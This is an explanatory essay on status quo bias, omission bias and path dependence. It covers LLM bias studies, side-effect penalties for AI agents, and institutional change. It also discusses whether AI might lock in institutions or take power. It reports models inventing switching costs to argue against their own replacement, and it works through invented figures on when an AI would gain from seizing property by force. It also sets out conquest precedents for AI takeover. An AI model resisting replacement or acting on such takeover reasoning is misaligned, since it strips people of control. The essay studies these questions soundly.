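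Suppose the old library is worth 10 and the new one would be worth 11, both figures are certain, and switching would involve no other losses. Someone who wants as much value as possible would replace the old library, but Cohen's conservative would keep it. She might still replace it for a library worth 50, or to make room for a hospital, because Cohen treated the reason to keep valuable things as one reason among others. He also thought this reason did not protect injustice, because injustice isn't valuable.

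Jacob Nebel argued in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) that if Cohen is right, some of what looks like status quo bias is reasonable. A reversal test alone can't show whether a councillor who favours whichever library exists is biased or values existing libraries as Cohen does.

Cohen's argument probably covers only a small part of the systems an AI would find. He opened with his own Oxford college, and his argument extends easily to old forests, cathedrals and some courts. But a payroll program is valuable only for what it does, so there would be no reason to regret replacing it with a better one. The argument also applies to new things once they exist. If an AI replaced an old building with a fine library, the next generation of conservatives would have a reason to keep the library.

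### What language models choose

Researchers have tested language models for omission bias more often than for status quo bias. Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing when action would be no worse. The two biases favour different choices when keeping something requires action, such as repairing a roof.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and several models. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). When asked, for example, whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health, the models were more likely than people to recommend leaving the law as it was.

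The largest difference came in questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job you hate that does a lot of good. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it required none. The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Rewording a question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7.

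In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 moral dilemmas, each written in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver asks, and in the second the friend will do so unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" to both asking and objecting has favoured inaction twice, even though the deer lives in one case and dies in the other.

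The models favoured inaction in both versions between 6.3 and 55.0 per cent of the time. The average was about 30 per cent on dilemmas that Lee and colleagues had chosen as likely to bring out the bias, and 17 per cent on a random sample. The rate was lower in larger models than in smaller ones from the same family, falling from 55 to 30 per cent in Google's Gemma, from 49 to 11 in Meta's Llama and from 27 to 17 in Alibaba's Qwen. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate but favoured action in both versions 22.7 per cent of the time, so a model that isn't biased towards inaction may be biased towards action.

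However, inaction always meant answering "no" in this test, so a model that merely tends to say "no" would appear to have omission bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found such a tendency in an earlier generation of models. Rephrasing neutral A/B questions in English as yes/no questions increased answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 per cent.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the effect of the words "yes" and "no" from other causes by varying the question, the order of the answers and their labels. The study ran 1.35 million trials on ten newer models, using 20 dilemmas. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning turned off had the largest yes-no bias, at −0.91. The answer word accounted for −0.70 of this and the answer's position for −0.21. The model had almost no tendency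 to reject proposals as such. GPT-5.6 Luna looked nearly unbiased on the usual test but had a bias of 0.42 towards approving whatever the question proposed. Huang didn't test omission bias, but the results suggest that some of the apparent preference for inaction in other studies is a preference for one answer word over the other.

Direct measurements of status quo bias in models are harder to find. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grouped it with three other biases, including the sunk cost fallacy. Together, the four biases shifted three models' answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale, but we can infer little from this about status quo bias on its own.

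### Loyalty to a role or an earlier answer

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) came close to testing whether an AI would replace an existing system. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, they asked 23 models whether an organisation should keep its present AI system or install a new one that scored slightly better. Each model considered the same scores twice, once in the role of the present system and once as the proposed replacement.

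Most of the models reversed their decision to suit their role in more than 40 per cent of the 1,000 scenarios. The rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. When playing the present system, the biased models often invented switching costs or risks that weren't in the scenario, but they dismissed the same costs as negligible when playing the replacement.

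The models favoured whichever system they were supposed to be, though some may have been playing the part. Status quo bias would instead have led them to keep the present system in both roles. Migliarini and colleagues count that pattern as consistent, since a model might sincerely think the improvement too small to justify a change. Reasoning reduced the models' preference for their assigned system. A version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason reversed itself between roles in 33.2 per cent of scenarios, compared with 76.6 per cent for the ordinary version. If an AI like these managed a power grid, it would be unwise to rely on the AI's own estimate of the cost of replacing it.

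Models can also stick to their earlier answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models about the latitudes of cities, offered them advice and let them answer again. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1 per cent when it was shown. An AI with this tendency might keep its own designs more often than other people's. But the models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, so the tendency was easy to weaken, as it was in the coding agent whose reuse of its own functions depended on its instructions.

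### Choosing and imitating

A model that predicts human bias correctly needn't be biased itself. Pilli and Nallur gave models based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 each participant's details and conversation, and asked them to choose as that person would. The models reproduced the human preference for the status quo. In a larger study of 1,648 people, *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), GPT-4 models matched human choices better than GPT-5 and open models did. This doesn't show that GPT-4 itself has more status quo bias. Cheung and colleagues asked models to emulate people's decisions or advise on them, so their study also mixes imitation with the model's own judgement.

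Models sometimes adopt preferences that they have only read about. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that two currencies had equal value but that people preferred 11 units of one to 12 of the other. When the models chose for themselves, they favoured the popular currency, though less so when it cost them more. They also became more loss-averse after reading research that described loss aversion as a bias. Since loss aversion is one explanation of status quo bias, a model might pick up some attachment to existing things from human writing.

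Cheung and colleagues found a different source for omission bias: the tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. Llama 3.1 had the bias after Meta tuned it as a chatbot, but the version trained only to predict text didn't, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. If companies introduced the bias in training, they can presumably train it out, so today's results are a poor guide to how a much more advanced AI would choose. Companies may not want to remove every bias, though. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that rules of thumb often serve people well, and that developers have to decide which ones a model should keep.

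### Agents designed to avoid change

Some researchers have tried to give AI an aversion to change. They worried about side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it that the vase mattered. Listing everything that matters is impossible, so they looked for a general penalty on disruption.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed one in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). It measures how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. In its simplest form, the agent maximises

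R(a) − λ × (1/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|.

R(a) is the ordinary reward for action a. Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could achieve another goal, i, after that action, and Qᵢ(nothing) is how well it could achieve that goal after doing nothing. The agent averages the size of the difference between these two values over n such goals and multiplies the average by a weight, λ.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for replacing a substation and 8 for adapting it. Replacing it changes the agent's ability to reach three other goals by +6, −4 and −2, an average absolute change of 4. Adapting it changes that ability by +1, −2 and 0, an average absolute change of 1.

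| Weight λ | Replace: 10 − 4λ | Adapt: 8 − λ | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | Replace |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 0 | Adapt |
| 9 | −26 | −1 | 0 | Do nothing |

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because its designers also wanted to discourage an agent from gaining power. It would therefore penalise an agent for building a large new industry, even if the agent left every existing factory untouched.

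*Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) proposes penalising an agent only for making states of the world harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. If the agent breaks a vase, it is penalised because it can never return to a world with that vase intact. If it only moves the vase, the penalty is small because it can move it back. Such an agent would be more reluctant to demolish a neighbourhood than to renovate a factory, because a demolished neighbourhood is so hard to restore.

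Such a penalty needs a baseline, and the obvious ones have problems. An agent that compares the world with its starting state may try to stop people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, it would prevent a person from eating a meal. An agent that compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted may undo its own good work, for instance by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, collecting the reward, and putting the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems, but the agent treats the results of its own earlier actions as the new status quo.

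### What the state of the world reveals

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah et al., 2019) describes a reason for an AI to preserve particular things. By the time a robot arrives in a house, the people there have already arranged it to suit themselves. If a fragile vase is intact in the middle of a busy room, they have probably been walking round it. The robot can infer that they care about the vase, even if nobody has told it to protect it.

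Suppose people have crossed the room ten times and the vase is still intact. If they cared about it, they would certainly have avoided it. If they didn't care, each crossing had a 20 per cent chance of breaking it, so its chance of surviving all ten was 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A robot that initially treated both possibilities as equally likely should now put the probability that they care at about 90 per cent (1 ÷ 1.107 ≈ 0.90).

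Path dependence limits what an AI can infer about people's preferences from what already exists. A keyboard layout that no typist can change alone would survive whether people liked it or not, so its survival is almost no evidence of their preferences. An AI can learn a lot from things that would have disappeared if nobody had looked after them, and much less from things that were hard to remove. An AI that overlooked this difference might wrongly conclude that people want to keep systems they would rather replace.

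Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where the robot knew exactly how its actions worked. Lindner and colleagues extended it to simulated robots in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021). Turner and colleagues tested their penalty in larger computer-generated worlds in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), where it reduced side effects. All of these test environments were far simpler than a town or an electricity grid.

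Developers of language models have mostly relied on training and written guidance instead of a formula that penalises change. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to respect what they inherit and can't replace, and to take care not to break or remake it casually. This guidance is closer to Cohen's view than a penalty on change is, but the models may not follow it.

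### Would an AI without attachments replace freely?

Even an AI with no status quo bias might keep systems it could improve, because the other three grounds for keeping them could still apply.

Switching costs and uncertainty can give even an unbiased AI reason to keep an existing system. As the earlier comparison showed, adapting a system can cost less than replacing it when money can earn a high return elsewhere, and an unbiased AI would then adapt it. When a replacement is hard to undo, uncertainty can make waiting worth more than acting.

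Whether an AI would value existing things for themselves depends on its aims and on who directs it. An AI acting for the town would have a reason to keep the old library if the townspeople loved it, even if it had no view of its own about libraries. An AI that cared nothing for people or their buildings would lack this reason, but it would still need a use for the site or the materials that was worth the effort before it had a reason to demolish the library.

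These grounds would probably change at different rates as AI improved. Cheaper labour and faster installation would reduce many switching costs, and better simulation would remove some of the uncertainty. Neither would affect Cohen's reason for keeping the library, because he would keep it even if replacing it were free and the result certain. If so, whether old things were kept would depend less on the cost of replacing them and more on whether the AI, or the people directing it, valued them.

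## Institutions and how long early choices would last

People obey a court partly because they expect others to obey it, so a new court can have a building, judges and a full set of laws and still not work. Suppose a court orders a builder to repay a customer £500. He pays because he expects bailiffs to come if he doesn't, and the bailiffs would come because they expect the police to support them and the state to pay their wages. If everyone expected everyone else to ignore the court, its orders would have no effect.

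Cheap construction would do little to speed up the replacement of an institution. An AI could write a better legal code in an afternoon, but it would work only if people believed that judges, banks and neighbours would follow it. An institution can also change completely while its buildings and written rules stay the same. Because rules don't wear out as machines do, early choices about institutions could outlast all physical infrastructure.

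### Four ways to change a court

*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, by the political scientists Mahoney and Thelen, argues that shared expectations don't fully explain why institutions last. Rules give more to some people than to others, so those who benefit have to keep defending them. No rule can cover every case, so people also compete over what it means. Much gradual change happens in the gap between a rule and the way officials interpret or enforce it.

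Mahoney and Thelen's opening example is the British House of Lords, a chamber of hereditary aristocrats that the early Labour Party wanted to abolish. Instead, governments of different parties reduced its powers in 1911, added members appointed for life in 1958, and later removed most of the hereditary members. Mahoney and Thelen point out that the chamber, once a bastion of the aristocracy, ended up defending civil liberties.

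They distinguish four modes of change. A small-claims court can illustrate all four, with invented AI examples:

| Mode | What happens to the old rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace them | Parliament abolishes the court and gives its cases to an AI tribunal |
| Layering | They stay, with new rules added | Claimants must try an AI mediator before they can see a judge |
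| Drift | They stay, but changed circumstances alter their effect | AI makes claims easy to write, and nobody hires more judges |
| Conversion | They stay, but people use them for something else | A new government uses the court to approve an AI's decisions on debts |

Displacement can be slow. For example, businesses might write contracts that send disputes to a private AI arbitrator, until the court had so few cases that the government closed it. Drift can happen quickly if AI increases a court's workload. If the court decides 1,000 cases a year and AI raises the number of new claims from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, 5,000 cases will be waiting after five years. A new claimant would still have a legal right to a hearing, but the five-year delay would make that right much less useful.

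Displacement is replacement in the ordinary sense. Layering can modify an existing institution or add something new alongside it. Drift and conversion are harder to classify, because the institution stays in place but does something different. Judging AI's effect by the number of institutions it abolished would miss both of these changes.

Mahoney and Thelen expect the mode of change to depend on how easily defenders can block it and how much discretion the rules leave. Where defenders are strong, they can usually prevent displacement and conversion, but not layering or drift. For example, social democrats in Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but couldn't stop them from adding voluntary private pensions alongside. Where defenders are weak, precise rules favour displacement and vague ones favour conversion.

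AI could change how much discretion an institution's rules leave and who has it. If one AI applied the rules in every local office, officials would have less room to bend them. But whoever wrote the AI's instructions would gain the discretion that thousands of officials used to share, and could redirect the whole institution to a new purpose at once.

### Reforms that came with an army

Between 1792 and 1815, France occupied parts of Germany and replaced many of their laws. It introduced a civil code with equality before the law, ended the guilds' control over who could practise a trade, and abolished feudal obligations. In *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011) asked whether these imposed reforms helped or harmed the economy.

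They compared 19 German territories, eight of which France had controlled for 3 to 19 years. They measured prosperity by the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. They argue that France chose where to invade for defensive and ideological reasons, not because it expected some places to grow faster, so the occupation resembles an experiment.

In 1750, among the 13 territories west of the river Elbe, the urban share of the population was 8.1 per cent in those that France later controlled and 7.7 per cent in the others. By 1900, the shares were 43.6 and 35.6 per cent. After adjusting for lasting differences between territories, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that each year of French rule had raised the urban share by 0.63 percentage points by 1900, or about 12 points for the territories France held for 19 years.

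The estimate is imprecise. A joint test of the results for 1850, 1875 and 1900 gave a p-value of 0.05 when larger territories had more weight, and 0.46 when all territories counted equally. The p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if French rule had no effect. The size of the gap also depends on how one measures it. The French-controlled territories were 39 per cent more urban than the others in 1800 and only 22 per cent more in 1900, although France had already held the Rhineland for about five years by 1800.

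Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, object that 31 of the study's 57 reform dates are wrong. They also leave out the abolition of serfdom as a separate reform, because it had practically disappeared in much of Germany before the French came. Their corrections greatly change the average number of years for which the reforms had been in force by 1850:

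| Territories | Acemoglu and colleagues | Kopsidis and Bromley |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled by France | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Not controlled, west of the Elbe | 16.3 | 28.5 |
| Not controlled, east of the Elbe | 25.1 | 32.0 |

If the corrected dates are right, places France never controlled reformed almost as early as those it did, so the reforms can't explain much of a difference in growth. Kopsidis and Bromley think coal is a better explanation, because several regions began producing it shortly after 1840. Acemoglu and colleagues' estimate had changed little when they left out the Ruhr, but the Ruhr was only one of Germany's coalfields. Kopsidis and Bromley also doubt that the French occupations lasted long enough to change how people behaved. By their figures, about 64 per cent of the people under French control lived in territories France held for six years or less.

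In *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, another critic, Edwards (2021), used records of several hundred Prussian counties. Of the 238 that France had controlled, 204 were in the west, which was already more industrial. Around 1800, 9.7 per cent of people in western Prussia worked in manufacturing, compared with 3.6 per cent in the east. Once Edwards allowed for regional differences, he found no favourable effect of French rule. When Acemoglu and colleagues adjusted for longitude, their estimate for 1900 rose to 0.89. But Edwards compared far more places, so his result is probably the better guide to Prussia, though it doesn't cover southern Germany.

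Both sides draw wider conclusions than these data support. An earlier version of the study, by Acemoglu and colleagues, found no support for the view that institutions that evolve are inherently better than designed ones. Kopsidis and Bromley argue in *Explaining German Economic Modernization* that only regions that had begun gradual reforms in the eighteenth century were ready to move quickly to a market economy. The evidence doesn't show that the French reforms did lasting harm, and it only weakly supports the claim that they did lasting good.

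After the French left, people in the Rhineland who had gained from the French laws successfully fought to keep them. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old rulers returned and tried to undo the reforms. An AI could similarly impose a new legal system quickly, but the system would last only if enough people wanted to keep it or somebody kept enforcing it.

### Conquerors who kept the local officials

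Other conquerors have gained control without first replacing the administration. Kokotajlo's essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) uses three of them to argue that a small group with a modest technological advantage can take over a much larger society. Hernán Cortés invaded the Aztec empire with about 500 soldiers and Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168, and both relied heavily on local allies.

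Pizarro gave orders through the captive Inca emperor for months. After executing him, the Spaniards crowned other members of the royal family, and local lords went on collecting tribute and organising labour. Afonso de Albuquerque, who conquered ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, left the king of Hormuz on his throne as a vassal. A few hundred soldiers couldn't have governed millions of people without officials who already knew whom to tax and whom people obeyed.

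An AI that took power might do the same at first, since people already obey ministries and police forces. It would build on existing expectations, as it might build on an existing electricity grid. But keeping the old structure carries risks. Manco Inca, one of the emperors the Spaniards had crowned, rebelled in 1536 and besieged their forces in Cusco.

The Spaniards also changed the Inca institutions they had kept. In the 1570s a viceroy moved more than a million people into planned towns and used the Inca system of compulsory labour to supply silver mines with workers. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, this use of the labour system is a case of conversion.

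The comparison with AI has limits. Epidemics killed a large part of the American population and weakened its governments, which helped the invaders. Pizarro kept local officials partly because he had so few people of his own. An AI that could run millions of copies of itself wouldn't have that shortage, so it might need the old officials only until people had learned to obey the new ones.

### Would AI systems have reason to keep the law?

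In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems with their own aims could benefit from property and contract law. Without legal rights, such an AI has reason to fear that people will switch it off, and people have reason to fear that it will attack. Each may therefore want to strike first, even if both would be better off at peace. If the AI could own things and enforce contracts, it could gain from trading with people and would lose those gains by starting a conflict.

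Suppose an AI earns 10 a year from trade with people. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, continued trade is worth 200 to it today. Taking everything by force would bring in 350 but cost 200 in damage and risk. That leaves 150, so the AI does better to obey the law.

Now suppose that its robots learn to do most of what it used to pay people for, so trade earns it only 2 a year and is worth 40. Better weapons also cut the cost of a conflict to 50, which leaves 300 from using force. The same AI now does better to break the law, although nothing about its aims has changed. (These figures are invented.)

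One answer is that both sides can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. If an AI's time is limited, it can gain by leaving some work to people and concentrating on what it does best. But this shows only that the gain from trade is above zero, and an AI might get more from taking the land and energy people use than from anything they could sell it.

A stronger reason to keep property law may be that AI systems need it among themselves. If one group of AI systems seized human property, the others might wonder whether theirs would be next. But the law they kept wouldn't have to protect people. States have confiscated one group's property while continuing to enforce everybody else's contracts. On this argument, property law could last for a very long time but include people only while that benefited the AI systems or they valued including them.

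### When institutions keep their form

People could also lose control without any AI seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people for work, taxes, military service and ideas. If AI takes over those roles, these institutions can continue without the pressure that made them respond to people.

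Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would cut off most of its income. If AI companies later provide 90% of revenue, a strike would cost the government at most 10%. People would still have the vote, and ministers would still answer questions in parliament, but a government that ignored voters between elections would lose much less by doing so.

Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. AI companies that earn most of the money could pay for more political influence. AI systems that produce most of the news and entertainment could affect what voters want. Each company or ministry that replaced people with AI might have a good reason to do so, even if nobody wanted the combined result.

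This would be drift and conversion throughout society, though the same parliament, central bank and courts might remain. The choice between replacing and adapting institutions may therefore matter less than whether people have any power over them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this account for leaving out conflict and resistance. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe people almost as onlookers and include only the feedback that makes the problem worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, which could slow the process, reverse it or redirect it. The paper's examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI.

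Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. The upheaval could happen before the technology arrives, or even if it never does. For instance, workers who believed that AI had caused a wave of redundancies might mobilise against it even if the real cause was bad management. Jedlička also expects results to differ between the European Union, China and the United States, because they have different laws and different relations between workers, companies and the state.

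Jedlička's criticism is stronger against the claim that gradual disempowerment would run smoothly than against the claim that it would make people easier to ignore. Whole societies do seem unlikely to lose power without a fight. But Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, and Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI-assisted security forces could contain a revolt. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios needed scripts. If gradual disempowerment happened as Kulveit and colleagues describe, a strike would be most effective early on, while people's work was still needed, but the losses might not yet be large enough to provoke one.

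### How an AI could enforce a constitution

Institutions have changed partly because the people who run them die and their successors want different things. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could remove this source of change. They think that with enough investment, AI-run institutions could pursue almost any chosen goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

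In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill describes how AI might make institutions last. Suppose a government or alliance with no military rivals wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then gives that AI authority over the army and police, or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AI in several places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. From time to time, it starts up the original AI to check that the versions in service haven't changed their goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the American constitution.

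Storing the AI accurately is the easiest part. Suppose there are three copies, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping before the next check. If the system restores whichever value most copies share, an error remains only when the same bit flips in at least two copies. For any given bit, the chance of that is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion, and more copies would reduce it further.

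Keeping an exact copy of the original AI isn't enough, because the AIs in service have to learn about a changing world, and learning might alter their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting them often, testing them in simulations and having several of them vote on difficult decisions. If nine AIs each have an independent 10 per cent chance of judging a case wrongly, the chance that a majority does so is only about 0.09 per cent. But voting doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, as they might after hearing the same persuasive argument. The institution could then consult a fresh copy of the original that hadn't heard the argument.

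This would close much of the gap in which Mahoney and Thelen find gradual change. Today a constitution can drift because circumstances change and its drafters aren't there to say what they would have wanted. A stored AI could answer questions about situations nobody had foreseen. It might not say what the drafters would have said, but it could give the same answer every time.

Some institutions might still change from within. Finnveden and colleagues allow that AIs free to think about ethics might all reach similar conclusions, whatever goals they started with. An institution could prevent this by forbidding such thinking, or even by stopping all technological progress. Stopping progress could eventually be fatal, for instance if the institution had no means of leaving Earth by the time the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

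A lasting institution would also have to survive outside threats. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. It would then have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or becoming a rival of similar strength. MacAskill adds that two countries without a common ruler could also create a lasting treaty if each could inspect the other's AIs to confirm that they were loyal to the treaty.

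Finnveden and colleagues argue that all of this would be possible, not that it is likely. They point out that nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI the intended goals. If that problem remained unsolved, they think a future ruled by AI systems with unintended goals would be more likely than a return to ordinary politics. People might also choose not to create an institution they couldn't later change.

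### Would early effects wash out?

A common objection to planning for the distant future is that the effects of anything we do now will "wash out". Empires fall, religions split and laws change, so a choice made this century should hardly matter in a million years. Human extinction is the usual exception, because nobody would be left to reverse it.

MacAskill replies that an event can escape the objection if it meets three conditions:

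1. It is path-dependent, meaning that history could easily have gone another way.
2. Its effects are extremely persistent. On average, they last for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation.
3. Its influence on the value of the future is predictable, so that knowing about the event should change how good we expect the distant future to be.

The railway gauge meets the first condition and could meet the second if people kept using it for long enough. But it fails the third, because nobody has a reason to think a distant future with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart would be better or worse than one with rails 5 feet apart. A world government run by a cruel dictator who never died could meet all three.

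How long the effects of an early choice last depends on how often upheavals erase them. Suppose the chance of such an upheaval is 10 per cent per century. The chance that the choice still matters after 10,000 years is then 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If the chance of an upheaval fell to one in a million per century, the choice would have a 99 per cent chance of still mattering after a million years. History is good evidence for something like the first rate, but MacAskill argues that AI could lower it.

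He gives other reasons, besides AI-enforced constitutions, why early choices might last. Leaders might stop dying of old age, or exist as software. People could design their successors, including AI ones, to share their values. If civilisation had discovered nearly every important technology, no new invention would upset the balance of power. A single world power would have no foreign rivals. If defence became much easier than attack, several powers could each hold their territory indefinitely.

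MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably at first but always settles in one slot. The comparison illustrates why past change doesn't prove there will be future change, but it doesn't show that society will settle too. We know that friction slows a roulette wheel, while most of the technologies that are supposed to slow social change don't exist yet. AI could cause more upheaval than usual while they are being developed, as Jedlička expects.

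A group could make its power permanent in stages. In what Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government that is safe for 10 years uses that time to make itself safe for another 20, then uses those 20 to secure 40 more, and so on. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to start this process. The values of the founders of the United States have lasted in modified form for about 250 years, and if those values end up in institutions that AI enforces, the founders might turn out to have started it.

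But longer terms alone don't make power permanent. To reach escape velocity, a government also has to reduce its risk of failure quickly from one step to the next. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success, a government has only about a 35 per cent chance of completing ten steps (0.9¹⁰), which would take 10,230 years, and its chance of surviving would keep falling towards zero with each further step. If the risk of failure instead started at 10 per cent and halved at every step, the chance of lasting indefinitely would be about 81 per cent.

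MacAskill himself thinks the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. The variance is 50² = 2,500. If events this century changed the odds to 79 to 21 in favour of one outcome or the other, the variance would fall to 0.79 × 0.21 × 100² ≈ 1,660, about a third less. In this simple case, his estimate means that by 2100 the odds would be almost four to one, and people this century would have helped decide which outcome was more likely.

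He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people, such as which country or group comes to dominate. The figure is a personal judgement, and someone who expected frequent upheavals to continue would give a much lower one. Yet even a small chance of settling something for millions of years could matter greatly to anyone who cares about people that far in the future.

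Some early choices may not look political. Jedlička points out that decisions about how to train today's models, including what they refuse to discuss, can leave traces in later models. If later AI systems helped to train their successors, a company's choices about one product could affect institutions long after that product was discontinued. But developers can retrain models to remove unwanted behavior, so these traces would last only if nobody noticed them or the people in charge wanted to keep them.

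### New buildings and old aims

A society could rebuild everything physical and still depend on its past. In the earlier estimate, if an economy doubled its plant every year, old plant would make up only about 2 per cent of the total after five years. But the new plant would serve the aims of whoever was in charge when the rebuilding began.

Suppose two alliances are competing to control the first AI able to run an industrial explosion. One wants to leave most rivers wild and share income widely. The other wants as much industrial output as possible for its own leaders. Whichever wins gives the AI its aims and sets up a constitution to protect them. After 100 years, every machine, road and power station from before the contest might be gone, but whether most rivers were wild would still depend on which alliance had won.

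If the contest could have gone either way, that world would be strongly path-dependent, even though no old keyboard, gauge or street plan had survived. Someone who looked only at the age of the equipment would wrongly conclude that the past had stopped mattering. It is also possible to read too much into what survives. The House of Lords kept its name and its place in Parliament, but those would be a poor guide to what its medieval founders wanted.

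The winner's aims would matter less if both alliances' AIs came to the same view of what was good, as Finnveden and colleagues think possible. They would also matter less if the winner still had powerful rivals. An alliance that had to match its rivals' output to survive might dam the rivers it had meant to leave wild, whereas without rivals it could leave them wild for as long as it liked.
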